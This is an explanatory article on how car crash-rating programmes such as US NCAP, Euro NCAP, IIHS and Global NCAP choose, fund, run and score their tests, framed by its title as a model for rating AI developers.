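# New Car Crash Ratings: How Voluntary Safety Tests Converged, and What They Offer for Rating AI Developers

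## What crash-rating programmes are and where the law stops

A new car crash rating scores how well a car protects people in a crash and, in recent versions, how well it helps its driver avoid one. Rating organisations crash new cars into barriers with instrumented dummies in the seats, score the results and publish them so that buyers can compare models. Most of these organisations use the name New Car Assessment Programme, or NCAP, which goes back to a programme that the United States government set up in 1978. A car with no stars can still be sold as long as it meets the law. Outside organisations now grade the companies that build the most capable AI models, and they have no more legal power over those companies than a crash tester has over a car maker.

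### How a car becomes legal to sell

The law sets a minimum level of safety that every new car must meet. In the United States, this minimum is set by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) administers. The maker must certify that its car complies (NHTSA, 2020); NHTSA does not certify vehicles. The maker needs a reasonable basis for certifying the car, but this does not have to be a crash test. According to SEMA, a trade association for aftermarket parts, engineering analysis or computer simulation can be enough.

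The government checks cars afterwards. According to the American Automotive Policy Council, which represents American car makers, NHTSA can pick a new car from any dealer's lot and test it, and a maker whose car falls short faces fines and possible legal action. The maker must also notify the agency and the car's owners and provide a remedy, duties covered in NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026).

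In the European Union and other countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, a national authority must approve a model before the maker can sell it. This system is called type approval. The American Automotive Policy Council described the American system as "trust-but verify" and the UN system as "verify-but-trust". It added that many makers find the American system more stringent, but the Council was defending that system, so its claim should be treated with some caution.

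Either way, a car is legal or it is not. Every new car in a showroom is legal, so a buyer cannot use legality to choose between them.

### What a rating adds

The legal minimum was also very low in the mid-1990s. According to *20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017), by the British motoring club the AA, the law required only one crash test, a frontal impact at 30 mph with no dummies in the car and no published result. Whether a car passed depended on how far the steering wheel moved. The EU agreed on stricter front and side tests, after the car industry had lobbied to weaken them, but these did not apply to new models until 1998 or to all new cars until October 2003.

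A rating programme tests cars under conditions harsher than, or different from, those the law sets, grades them on a scale and publishes the grades. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) calls the agency's programme "a consumer information program, not a compliance program", and explains that the information concerns performance beyond the minimum standards. Euro NCAP, the European programme, also says its requirements generally go beyond the law. It argues that informed buyers bring new safety technology onto the market faster than regulation alone would.

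It is hard to say exactly how far a good rating exceeds the legal minimum, because there is no official conversion between the two. The AA equated the stricter EU tests with roughly one star out of the four then available. What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?* gives one star out of today's five to a car that only meets the regulations. These are rules of thumb. The Rover 100, a small British hatchback, got one star in the first European results, but Euro NCAP (1997) noted that the forces on the dummy's head and knees and the movement of the steering wheel exceeded the limits in the coming EU rules. The programme ran its frontal test at a higher speed than those rules would. The car was still legal, and according to the AA, Rover could have kept selling it unchanged until 2003.

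Ratings can't be used to compare all cars. Euro NCAP advises buyers to compare only cars of similar size and weight, because a heavy car has an advantage over a light one that the stars don't reflect. It also advises them to check the year of the test, because the requirements get stricter over time. Euro NCAP chooses which models to test partly by how many people buy them, and What Car? says it covers around 90% of models. Buyers know that an unrated car meets the legal requirements, but not how safe it is beyond that.

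### Dummies, barriers, overlap and stars

Each programme publishes a document, its protocol, that fixes how to run and score a test. The protocols share a small vocabulary.

A crash dummy is a jointed model of a human body with sensors inside it. Engineers use the sensor readings to calculate injury criteria, which are numbers that represent the risk of a particular injury. They trust these numbers more than what they can see. For example, IIHS (2026), the American insurers' institute, recently crashed a 1996 Chevrolet Blazer head-on into a 2026 one, and the head of the dummy in the older car came off. The institute said this was unlikely to happen to a human driver. It judged the crash by the sensor readings, which showed that a driver would almost certainly have serious injuries to the head or neck and to both legs.

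The barrier stands in for whatever the car hits. It may be a rigid block or have an aluminium honeycomb face that crushes somewhat like the front of another car. In a side test, the barrier moves into a stationary car. The AA's *New car safety ratings* describes early European side tests in which a trolley carried a deformable barrier into the driver's door.

Overlap is the share of the car's width that strikes the barrier in a frontal test. A 40% overlap test resembles a head-on crash between two cars that are partly in each other's path, while a 25% test resembles a crash that clips the car's front corner, or one where the car runs off the road into a tree. Both load only part of the front structure, which makes it harder to keep the passenger compartment intact. A full-width test spreads the load but stops the car more abruptly, so it demands more of the seat belts.

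Driver assistance covers systems that warn the driver, brake or steer to help avoid a crash. The best known is automatic emergency braking, or AEB, which uses sensors such as radar and cameras to detect an imminent collision and brakes without the driver's input. Euro NCAP has long called driver assistance "safety assist".

Euro NCAP combines its results into a rating from zero to five stars, though the maximum was four in its early years. The American government programme gives stars for crash and rollover tests and a checkmark for each driver assistance system that meets its requirements. IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test and names the best performers Top Safety Pick or Top Safety Pick+.

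### Who runs the programmes and who pays

The American government programme, US NCAP, is the oldest of the four considered here. NHTSA established it in 1978 under a consumer-information title of the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act of 1972, and began frontal crash tests in 1979. The agency added side impact tests in 1996, rollover assessments in 2000, and driver assistance from model year 2011.

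Euro NCAP dates its founding to 1996 and its first results to early 1997. The AA counts itself among the founding members, along with the British transport department, the Swedish and Dutch governments and the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs that also governs motorsport. Membership has since widened, and Euro NCAP now describes its backers as a consortium of European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies. As it says, it is neither a government agency nor part of the car industry, though a good deal of its money is public. What Car? describes it as a non-profit funded by its members and European governments.

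The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is older than any NCAP but came later to crash ratings. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, three insurance associations founded it in 1959 to support other people's road safety work. It became a research organisation a decade later under William Haddon, a doctor who had been the first head of federal highway safety. It opened a crash laboratory in 1992 and issued its first crash ratings in 1995. More than 100 insurance companies fund it, and together they account for 94% of American private car liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Each contributes in proportion to the premiums it collects. No car maker is among the funders, and because insurers pay out when people get hurt, their interests are broadly aligned with those of car occupants. The institute tells prospective members that it does not lobby, although it describes itself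 in its own history as one of the advocates who "lobbied for decades" for an airbag requirement.

Global NCAP is a British charity, registered in 2011 and for some years called Towards Zero Foundation. Its *Objectives* include technical support and quality assurance for rating programmes in emerging markets, and it has also run its own crash tests on cars sold in India and Africa. In 2016 its head, David Ward, named Bloomberg Philanthropies and the FIA Foundation, a road safety charity, as its two main sources of revenue. In 2024, however, most of its income came from "vehicle sponsorship". Global NCAP's *Financial Statements 31 December 2024* (2024) record €4.39 million of sponsorship in a total income of €6.85 million, compared with €1.52 million from the Bloomberg Family Trust and €0.9 million from the FIA Foundation. Sponsorship had brought in only €1.11 million the year before. The accounts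 also list €2.94 million of "sponsored car expenditure", so the sponsorship seems to pay for testing particular cars. A further €45,294 appears under "DENSO and other grants". The grant from DENSO, which makes car parts, came with restrictions on its use, and Global NCAP's *SaferCarsForIndia Timeline* states that component makers have never funded its crash testing.

| Programme | Began | Run by | Main funders | Standing in law |
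|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NCAP | Set up 1978, first frontal tests 1979 | NHTSA, a federal agency | US government | A 1972 statute provides for it; no maker has to score well |
| Euro NCAP | Founded 1996, first results 1997 | Independent non-profit body | Member governments, motoring clubs, consumer and insurance bodies | No regulatory power, but governments are members |
| IIHS | Founded 1959, crash ratings from 1995 | Private non-profit institute | Car insurers | No official role |
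| Global NCAP | Registered 2011 | UK charity | Vehicle sponsorship, Bloomberg, FIA Foundation | No official role; campaigns for stronger legal minimums |

The four programmes differ, then, in how far they are outside the law. US NCAP was created by statute, and the only voluntary part is how well a car scores. Because a public agency runs it, changes go through official notices, and the industry can press for delay much as it would with a regulation. In late 2024 NHTSA announced that it would add a pedestrian protection assessment and four more driver assistance technologies for model year 2026. The following April the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents makers and suppliers, asked NHTSA to postpone the changes by at least a year, partly because the agency had not yet published the pedestrian test procedures. In September 2025 NHTSA moved the changes to model year 2027.

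Euro NCAP has no such statute, but the governments among its members also enforce the legal minimum that its ratings are meant to exceed. IIHS can change a test without any public authority's approval. Global NCAP has no official power either, and part of its work is persuading governments to adopt the UN's minimum standards as law.

### How car makers first reacted

In July 2026, when Euro NCAP announced the first results under its newest protocols, it said that many car makers had openly resisted independent crash testing in 1996 and had claimed that such safety expectations were neither practical nor financially viable (*A new benchmark for vehicle safety*, 2026). Euro NCAP's account of its early opponents is bound to flatter it a little, but newspapers of the time confirm that they were hostile.

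The first results, for seven small cars, came out on 4 February 1997. In *Nice car*, a news report in The Independent that week, Roger King of the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the British industry's trade body, accused the testers of deliberately designing tests that cars would fail. He said cars were not built to these standards and "cannot possibly meet them". Rover objected that the tests were too fast and more severe than the law required. Adrian Hobbs of the Transport Research Laboratory, which had carried out the tests, replied that his team had to consider speeds at which people were likely to die. Hansard (1996) records that the government had told Parliament the year before that makers could witness the tests and see the results, so the results can hardly have surprised them.

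King's complaint was correct in one sense, because makers had built their cars to meet or somewhat exceed the legal minimum, and the programme measured something else. Even the newspaper reported that all seven cars had "failed", although a star rating has no pass mark.

A few days later Green (1997), a motoring columnist on the same newspaper, wrote scornfully about the industry's arguments. The trade body and Rover had complained that the crashes were unrepresentative and that the frontal test ran at 40 mph, when the forthcoming official test would run at 35 mph. One spokesman had argued that a front end strong enough for a 40 mph crash would endanger the people in the car ahead in a nose-to-tail collision. Green thought this absurd, but the argument had more merit than he allowed, since Euro NCAP now assesses the danger a car poses to the occupants of the vehicle it hits. Neither newspaper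 piece records an objection about cost, so they neither confirm nor contradict that part of Euro NCAP's recollection.

Some of the opposition came before there were any results. The Independent reported that carmakers in continental Europe had fought to keep the programme from getting European funding, and that Martin Bangemann, the European commissioner for industry, had written to safety organisations in 1996 to warn that such tests could damage the "brand image" of European manufacturers. British ministers, by contrast, welcomed the publicity. In June 1997 Glenda Jackson, then a transport minister, told Parliament she hoped the next results would create consumer pressure for better designs, as similar programmes had in the United States and Australia (Hansard, 1997).

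The best-known claim from the period is that no car could ever earn four stars. It is recorded mainly in later accounts by the AA, the European Commission and Matthew Avery, a participant from the start who is quoted in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests*, though King's words in February come close to it. The claim was disproved five months later, in July, when the programme published results for 13 family cars and Euro NCAP (1997) gave one of them, the Volvo S40, four stars.

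## Choosing a danger and turning it into a repeatable test

In 1997 the British car industry complained that Euro NCAP's crash tests were unrepresentative. Every rating programme is open to that complaint, because real crashes happen at any speed and angle and to people of any size, and a laboratory can afford to reproduce only a few of them. A programme's organisers have to decide which crashes matter most, then specify each test precisely enough that a second laboratory could repeat it and get much the same result.

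### Starting from crash records

Testers usually start by searching the records of real crashes for the people who still die or suffer serious injuries in modern cars. IIHS found one such group in crashes that load only the outer edge of a car's front. Insurance Journal (2012) reported the institute's finding that these small overlap crashes made up nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in a front seat. The 40% overlap test, which IIHS had run since 1995, doesn't reproduce them. The strong lengthwise beams that crumple and absorb energy in a frontal crash are set in from the car's corners. An obstacle that catches only the outer quarter of the front can miss these beams and push the front wheel and suspension back towards the driver's feet.

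The records can also reveal dangers to people outside the car. According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024), deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell from 32,043 in 2001 to 26,325 in 2021, while pedestrian deaths rose by 51%, from 4,901 to 7,388. The agency responded by adding tests of automatic braking for pedestrians and a separate assessment of how badly the front of a car injures the people it hits.

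In Europe the records pointed to milder crashes. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme*, by Ellway, Sandner and colleagues, gives the reasons for the crash tests that Euro NCAP introduced in 2026. It cites research showing that a significant proportion of injuries happen at fairly low speeds, that small women are at higher risk of leg injuries, and that older occupants are about twice as likely to be injured as younger ones. It adds that carmakers design belts and airbags mainly around a mid-sized man.

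### Speed, barrier and energy

The simplest way to make a crash test harder than the one the law requires is to run it at a higher speed. A car's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so if the same car goes through two tests, the ratio of the energies is the square of the ratio of the speeds.

NHTSA has run its frontal rating test at 35 mph since 1979, when the American legal test ran at 30 mph. A given car therefore had (35/30)² = 1.36 times as much kinetic energy in the rating test as in the legal one. Euro NCAP's early frontal test ran at 64 km/h, compared with 56 km/h for the test in UN Regulation 94, the standard behind the EU rules that began applying to new models in 1998. The car's kinetic energy was therefore (64/56)² = 1.31 times as high in the Euro NCAP test.

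Both comparisons are now out of date. In 2000, NHTSA issued a rule that raised the speed of the legally required test with belted dummies to 35 mph, in stages from September 2007, so the American rating test is no longer faster than the legal one. In 2020, Euro NCAP replaced its 64 km/h test with one in which the car and a trolley with a crushable front collide head-on, each travelling at 50 km/h.

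Euro NCAP now runs one test below the legally required speed. Until 2025 it also ran a full-width crash into a rigid wall at 50 km/h. Regulation now requires that test, so the programme has replaced it with a 35 km/h crash into a deformable barrier, as Ellway and colleagues explain. A car has about half as much kinetic energy at the lower speed, since (35/50)² = 0.49. It can still be hard to score well, because a seat belt stiff enough to hold a large man in a violent crash may break an older woman's ribs in a mild one. The programme applies stricter chest limits at the lower speed to encourage belts and airbags that adapt to the person and the crash.

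After choosing a speed, a programme has to state how far a laboratory may miss it. IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Crash Test Protocol (Version I)* (2012) allows a speed of 64.4 km/h plus or minus 1 km/h, and an overlap of 25% plus or minus one percentage point. The speed tolerance changes the energy by about 3% in either direction, which is small compared with the 31% or 36% difference that once separated the rating tests from the legal ones.

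### From sensor readings to injury limits

The best-known injury criterion is the head injury criterion, or HIC. It combines how hard the head accelerates or decelerates with how long this lasts:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

Here ā is the head's average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravitational acceleration (g), and the times are in seconds. A computer tries every pair of start and end times in the recording and keeps the largest result. In HIC-15, the version IIHS uses, the two times can be at most 15 milliseconds apart.

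Suppose the dummy's head decelerates at a steady 60 g for 15 milliseconds. Then 60^2.5 is about 27,900, and multiplying by 0.015 gives a HIC of about 418. At 80 g the result is about 859. Increasing the deceleration by a third roughly doubles the score because the formula raises deceleration to the power of 2.5.

IIHS's *Small Overlap Frontal Crashworthiness Evaluation Rating Protocol* (2012) sets the boundaries between good, acceptable, marginal and poor at HIC values of 560, 700 and 840. The middle figure is a published reference value for significant head injury, and the other two are 20% below and above it. The 60 g pulse would count as good and the 80 g pulse as poor. For a steady 15-millisecond pulse, only about 12 g separates good from poor, from 67 g to 79 g. A very brief impact adds little to HIC, so IIHS has a separate rule that can lower the head rating by one level if the head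 strikes a hard surface at more than 70 g.

HIC is one of 29 measurements from the dummy in the small overlap test. IIHS groups them into four body regions: head and neck, chest, thigh and hip, and legs and feet. Each region gets the rating of its worst result, so a good head reading can't make up for a bad neck reading.

Setting a limit is partly a matter of judgement. For example, one sensor measures chest compression, which is how far the belt and airbag push in the dummy's breastbone. Ellway and colleagues report that until 2015, for the dummy that represents an average man, Euro NCAP gave a car full marks for compression up to 22 mm and none beyond 50 mm. These limits corresponded to a 5% and a 50% risk of an injury that doctors class as serious or worse. In 2012, IIHS still treated 50 mm on the same model of dummy as good. The two programmes crash cars differently, but a compression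 that earned no marks from Euro NCAP could earn the top grade for that measurement from IIHS.

In 2015, Euro NCAP tightened its 50 mm limit to 42 mm, which corresponds to a 25% risk. It now also accounts for age. With THOR, a newer dummy of the same size, a car loses all its points for this measurement at 60 mm in the 50 km/h test, a limit based on a 45-year-old, and at 54 mm in the 35 km/h test, based on a 65-year-old.

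High readings mean that some people in similar crashes would suffer serious injuries, but IIHS cautions that low readings don't rule this out. The dummy has one size and sits in one position, and a shorter driver who sits closer to the wheel may experience quite different forces, especially if the cabin collapses. The institute therefore also measures how far seven points on the car's interior and three along the door frame have moved relative to the driver's seat. It reviews the high-speed film and gives demerits if, for instance, the dummy's head slides off the airbag. If a door opens in the crash, the car automatically gets a poor rating for that part of the assessment, whatever the sensors recorded.

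Testers can also go beyond a single dummy by varying the person and the speed, but this is expensive if each variation requires crashing a whole car. Euro NCAP now covers some of these variations, such as a large man at 56 km/h, with computer simulations and sled tests, in which part of a car undergoes the deceleration of a crash without being crashed. It counts the simulations only if they match the sled results closely enough.

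### The small overlap test and its first results

IIHS first published results for 11 midsize luxury and near-luxury cars, all 2012 models. In the test, a quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid five-foot-high barrier at 40 mph, with a belted dummy the size of an average man in the driver's seat (Claims Journal, 2012). The barrier has no crushable face, so it absorbs very little of the crash energy and leaves the rest to the car.

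Only the Acura TL and Volvo S60 earned a good rating. The Infiniti G was acceptable, and the Acura TSX, BMW 3 Series, Lincoln MKZ and Volkswagen CC were marginal. The Mercedes-Benz C-Class, Audi A4, Lexus IS and Lexus ES were poor. Price evidently didn't predict a car's rating, and neither did brand, since one Acura was rated good and another marginal.

Film stills in IIHS's rating protocol show part of what went wrong. When a car hits something with one front corner, it tends to rotate, and the dummy moves forward and sideways, towards the gap between the front airbag and the door. In the Lincoln, the dummy's head missed the front airbag completely. In the Lexus IS, no side airbag protected the head, and most of it moved outside the line of the driver's window. Even in the Volvo, the head slid off a narrow airbag into the gap. The Volvo received one demerit for this, which still allows a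 good rating for restraint.

A designer who tuned an airbag only for crashes that throw the driver straight ahead would have missed this problem. The new test also had a gap, because it struck only the driver's side, and some makers later strengthened only that side.

### A dummy in the back seat

Ten years later IIHS updated its oldest crash test but kept the same crash, in which the car hits an aluminium honeycomb barrier at 40 mph with 40% overlap. When IIHS launched the test in 1995, most vehicles were rated poor or marginal. By 2022 all of them were rated good, according to IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers* (2022), so the test no longer distinguished between cars.

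The institute's crash data showed that in cars from model year 2007 onward, belted people in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. The gap reflects better protection in the front and doesn't mean that back seats had become more dangerous. In older cars the main danger was that the front of the cabin would collapse, and people in the back sat further away from it. Cabins now keep their shape, and makers have given the front seats airbags and better belts. A tensioner pulls the belt tight the instant a crash begins, and a force limiter then lets out some webbing so that the belt doesn't crush the chest. Fewer than half of new vehicles had such belts in the back.

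IIHS placed a second dummy, the size of a small woman or a 12-year-old child, behind the driver. It added a pressure sensor to track where the shoulder belt lies across the chest. It also put greasepaint on the dummy's head to show whether the head touched anything. Engineers also check for "submarining", in which the body slides forward under the lap belt and the belt rides up into the abdomen.

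In the first round, IIHS tested 15 small SUVs that all had good ratings in the original test. It rated two good, one acceptable, three marginal and nine poor. In all nine poor performers, the sensors indicated a high risk of head, neck and chest injuries for the rear passenger. The two good cars were the Volvo XC40 and the Ford Escape, though the Escape's rating covers only those built after May 2022, when Ford adjusted the rear seat belts. IIHS later rated only four of 13 midsize SUVs good. None of the five vehicles in IIHS's *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* earned a good rating, and in all five the rear dummy submarined, or slid under the lap belt.

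In 2024 IIHS corrected its new measurements by adjusting the criteria to better account for variations in the position of the rear shoulder belt. This change in method altered several cars' ratings. The Toyota RAV4 dropped from acceptable to marginal. Among the midsize SUVs, the Subaru Ascent lost its good rating and the Nissan Murano moved up from poor to marginal. A buyer who compared the RAV4's old and new ratings might easily have thought something was wrong with the car.

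This was the first American frontal crash test with a dummy in the back seat. Ellway and colleagues note that Euro NCAP had put dummies representing small women in both the front and the rear of its full-width test in January 2015, almost eight years earlier.

### Testing brakes that act without the driver

A crash test ruins the car, but a test of automatic braking uses a soft imitation car as the target, so testers can use the real car again straight away. Several programmes now use much the same target. Reusing the car lets a programme test many situations, though it then has to decide how many failures to tolerate.

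NHTSA chose to tolerate none. Its December 2024 notice lists 19 conditions for "crash imminent braking", in which the car brakes by itself, and 17 for "dynamic brake support", in which the car adds force when the driver brakes too weakly.

In five of the 19 conditions, the car approaches a stationary target at speeds from 40 to 80 km/h. In another five, the target is moving at 20 km/h. In eight more, the car and target start 12 or 40 metres apart, both travelling at either 50 or 80 km/h, and the target then slows at 0.3 or 0.5 g. The last condition tests for false alarms: the car drives over a steel plate at 80 km/h and must not brake harder than 0.25 g. The brake support tests follow the same pattern, with approach speeds of up to 100 km/h, and a robot presses the brake pedal one second after the car's warning.

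Testers run each condition once. They begin each series at the lowest speed. If the car touches the target, they stop testing and the car fails the whole braking assessment. It also fails if it starts braking before warning the driver, even if it would have stopped in time.

If runs were independent, a car with a 97% chance of passing each one would have a 56% chance of passing all 19 (0.97¹⁹) and a 33% chance of passing all 36 runs of the two braking tests together. To have a 90% chance of passing the 19, it would need to succeed in 99.4% of runs. Real runs aren't independent, since a car that can stop from 80 km/h will nearly always stop from 40, so a reliable system's true chance is probably better than 56%, but the rule still leaves very little room for error. If testers instead ran each condition seven times and required five successes, the same car would pass all 19 conditions about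 98% of the time, but the testers would need 133 runs.

NHTSA applies the same rule to the other functions in its programme.

| Function | Conditions, all to be passed | Chance of passing all at 0.97 each, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Crash imminent braking | 19 | 56% |
| Dynamic brake support | 17 | 60% |
| Pedestrian braking, daylight | 36 | 33% |
| Pedestrian braking, darkness | 34 | 36% |
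| Blind spot warning | 20 | 54% |
| Blind spot intervention | 12 | 69% |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | 50 | 22% |

A rule this strict needs clear procedures, because a sound car could fail if an instruction is ambiguous. When NHTSA postponed the new tests to model year 2027, it said it would use the extra time to try them on 2025 cars, correct errors and conflicts, and make the results easier to reproduce.

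Early findings from those trials show that current systems have trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, according to NHTSA's press release of 24 November 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency cited this when it proposed moving the legal deadline for automatic emergency braking from 2029 to 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that the rating programme for 2027 cars nevertheless already includes the new tests.

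### Leaving the test track

Some driver assistance can't be judged on a track. A car that displays the current speed limit gets it from cameras and digital maps, and has to handle each country's signs. Euro NCAP's *On-road driving* gives this as the reason for testing on public roads, and adds that overestimating the limit can be dangerous and underestimating it frustrates the driver. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC)'s *Euro NCAP* (2026) notes that the EU has required speed assistance on new types of vehicle since 2022. ETSC welcomed the road tests because such a system works only as well as its information about limits.

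Until 2025, Euro NCAP's test route was about 100 km long. From 2026 it covers at least 2,000 km in several countries, on urban, interurban and motorway roads, by day and by night. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance* (2024), a draft of the protocol, proposed measuring accuracy by the share of the distance over which the car displays the right speed limit and by the share of changes in the limit ("events") that it gets right. A car would need more than 80% on each measure to get the points for that measure.

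Euro NCAP published the first results in July 2026. The BMW iX3 recognised 86% of sign changes correctly and had the right speed limit for 97% of the distance. The ZEEKR 7GT scored 79% and 89%. Under the draft's standard, the ZEEKR would have just missed the points for sign changes. Both cars still got five stars, since speed limits are only a small part of the rating.

The two measures differ because a wrong limit on a short stretch of road counts as a full error by event but adds little by distance. If each of the BMW's mistakes lasted until the next change of limit, the stretches it got wrong were on average about a fifth as long as a typical one. A driver who mostly uses motorways would rarely notice the mistakes, but one in a town with many changes of limit would see more of them than they would expect from the 97% figure.

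The two cars' percentages aren't exactly comparable, because the cars didn't read the same signs. The BMW drove through Italy, France, Germany and Austria, and the ZEEKR through Spain and France, so part of the seven-point difference in recognising signs may come from the routes. Nobody can repeat such a drive exactly, because signs, roadworks, light and weather all change. By contrast, any laboratory can set up the same 19 conditions for NHTSA's braking tests, but a car that passes may still meet a situation on the road that the tests don't include.

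Inaccurate speed-limit displays have also appeared outside Euro NCAP's new test. *Speed limit warning fail* (Hyde, 2026) reported that Thatcham Research, an insurer-funded British research centre, had found an MG ZS displaying the wrong limit one time in four.

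## Getting the car, paying for the test and checking the maker's own results

A crash test helps buyers only if the tested car matches the ones on sale. Car makers know the protocols in advance, and they want a well-equipped car tested at a time that suits them. The programmes can't afford to buy and crash every model, so they accept some help from makers and try to limit what makers can gain by it.

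### Who chooses the car and who pays

Euro NCAP's members, car makers and outside organisations can all nominate a car. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) makes whoever nominates a car its sponsor, who pays for the tests, the assessment and the publication of the result. Each member sponsors at least one test a year, usually of a model that matters in its own market, according to Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing*. Makers often sponsor their own models, and the tests are the same whoever the sponsor is.

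A maker can't keep a car out of Euro NCAP's programme, because a member can nominate any model on sale that has no valid rating. The maker can refuse to cooperate, but parts of the assessment need its data, such as predicted results. If a member sponsors the assessment, Euro NCAP gives the car no score for any part for which the maker withholds data. If the maker sponsors it, testing can't start until the maker supplies the data.

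The sponsor also normally chooses the laboratory, which might be lenient if it hopes for more work from the maker. Euro NCAP has the final say, and it doesn't let one brand use the same laboratory more than three times in a row.

IIHS buys the cars it crashes from dealers, "just like an ordinary consumer", as its *About our tests* puts it. PropertyCasualty360's *Crash test* (2017) reported that the institute tends to pick the midsize cars and SUVs with the largest market share and usually leaves out expensive niche models and vehicles over 5,000 pounds. Makers can also nominate a car, and they reimburse IIHS for its price if the test wasn't already scheduled. According to Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested*, one reason makers ask is that IIHS sometimes changes the criteria for its Top Safety Pick award and can't retest every car.

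For the American government's crash ratings, NHTSA selects and acquires the cars itself and has contractors run the crash tests. Its pedestrian and driver assistance assessments start from the maker's own results instead.

| Programme | Who puts a car forward | Who pays | Can the maker keep a car out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP | Members, makers or third parties | Whoever nominates the car | No, a member can nominate it |
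| IIHS | IIHS, mostly by sales; makers can ask | IIHS; the maker refunds the car's price for an unscheduled test | No, IIHS can buy it from a dealer |
| US NCAP, crash ratings | NHTSA | NHTSA | No |
| US NCAP, pedestrian protection and driver assistance | The maker | The maker for its own tests, NHTSA for checks | Yes, by submitting nothing |
| Global NCAP, Indian tests | Global NCAP | Sponsors and donors | Not by refusing to cooperate |

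### Paying for better timing

Sponsorship can give a maker some control over when a rating appears. If a Euro NCAP member nominates a model that is about to be replaced, the maker can ask Euro NCAP to test the new version instead. If that would push the result into a later publication year, the maker has to take over as sponsor. This is sensible because a rating for an outgoing car is useful only briefly, but it also lets a maker pay to avoid a poor rating for a car that is still on sale.

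When a maker sponsors a car that hasn't yet reached customers, Euro NCAP requires the result to come out within six months of the first deliveries, so early buyers could still go half a year without a rating. After six months, a member may take over.

A maker might also want a car rated before Euro NCAP raises its requirements, which it does every three years. Euro NCAP uses the date a car first goes on sale to decide which year's assessment applies, and it can suspend or annul the rating of a car that doesn't go on sale within a certain period.

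The rules are less clear about whether a sponsor can back out. Under them, nobody can cancel a sponsorship agreement, yet a sponsor can withdraw, in which case Euro NCAP may charge it for the costs so far. A maker that changed its mind could presumably withdraw, but a member could then nominate the same car.

### Testing the version that people buy

Most models come in several versions, and the more expensive ones often have more safety equipment. If a programme tested one of those, the star rating would mislead anyone who bought a cheaper version.

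Euro NCAP tests a car with the engine, body and other ordinary features of the best-selling version, but it generally counts only safety equipment that is standard across the whole range in its area. If the best-seller has optional safety equipment, the programme picks a car without it. Equipment doesn't count as standard if buyers can remove it from the order or must pay a subscription for it.

Global NCAP chose the entry-level version of each car in its Indian tests. In 2020, it published results for three cars. The Maruti Suzuki S-Presso, which had an airbag only for the driver, got zero stars for adult protection because of high readings in the front passenger's neck. The Hyundai Grand i10 Nios and the Kia Seltos, which had two airbags as standard, got two and three stars. Hyundai and Kia declined to recommend child seats for the test. Global NCAP went ahead anyway, and Kia's refusal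 reduced the Seltos's score for child protection in the crash to zero. A rating based on the cheapest version may understate the safety of more expensive versions, but that is safer than overstating the safety of the cheapest one.

Euro NCAP offers a second rating, called a dual rating, so that makers can get credit for good optional equipment. It is for cars that the maker expects to get three or four stars with standard equipment. The maker pays for the extra work and must ask before Euro NCAP selects the test cars. The optional "safety pack" can earn stars only for technology that helps the driver or avoids a crash, so a maker can't make an airbag optional and use it to reach five stars. The maker must offer the pack on every version in every country covered. Advertisements and price lists must show the standard rating, except in countries where the pack is standard, where they can show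 the higher one alone.

The maker must also commit to fitting the pack to at least half of the cars it sells while the rating is valid, and must report the share each year. If it fails to report, Euro NCAP suspends the dual rating and says so on its website. If it misses the 50% average, it can't apply for any more dual ratings, but by then the cars have been sold. Even a maker that keeps its commitment can sell half its cars without the pack, so if a model gets three stars as standard and five with the pack, half of its buyers may get the three-star version.

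Testing a single version of a model can also miss differences between versions. NHTSA considered applying the most popular version's pedestrian result to the whole model, as Euro NCAP does, but worried that this could give credit to versions that protect pedestrians quite differently. It decided to ask makers which trim levels and options they expect to perform differently, and to publish the answers alongside the results.

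### Special parts and second attempts

A test car can match the brochure and still differ from the cars customers buy. Euro NCAP requires test cars to be approved production models, selected at random from a source such as a dealer, a factory or the production line. It also publishes the car's software version, which matters for systems such as automatic braking.

If inspectors find a prototype part, even one that has nothing to do with safety, Euro NCAP repeats the test at the maker's expense and holds back the rating until it has the new result. If the maker refuses to pay, Euro NCAP may pay for the repeat itself and will publish that it found prototype parts. For the maker's next two models, it will choose the cars itself, for example from dealers' stock or on a factory visit, and wait at least a month after the first customers get theirs.

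Makers' staff can attend tests, which gives them another chance to interfere. ANCAP, the Australasian programme, encourages them to watch the preparation but forbids them to change anything that could affect the result, such as the position of a dummy. They must raise any objection with ANCAP. Euro NCAP (2026) warns that anyone involved in an incident may be barred from later tests.

A maker whose car does unexpectedly badly can ask Euro NCAP for a retest if the original test took place no later than four months after the first deliveries. The maker has to find the cause, change the production line, use a recall or something equivalent to update every car already built or sold, and pay for all the work. Euro NCAP publishes only the new result, so buyers never see the bad score, but owners get a safer car, which seems a fair exchange. Improvements to a car that already has a published rating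 go through a separate reassessment. They must be expected to raise the score by 10% in at least one of the four main areas, and the new rating appears next to the original.

### Crash tests run by the maker

IIHS accepts some crash tests that makers have run themselves. This lets a maker advertise a rating soon after a new design goes on sale, and IIHS doesn't have to obtain and crash a car itself. IIHS's *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024) sets out what the maker must send: video, photographs, measurements of how far the cabin caved in and the full recordings from the dummy's sensors. IIHS checks this evidence and can ask for more, but verification doesn't require repeating the crash. After settling the rating, IIHS destroys the detailed data and keeps only summary figures, so nobody can later recheck the result from its files.

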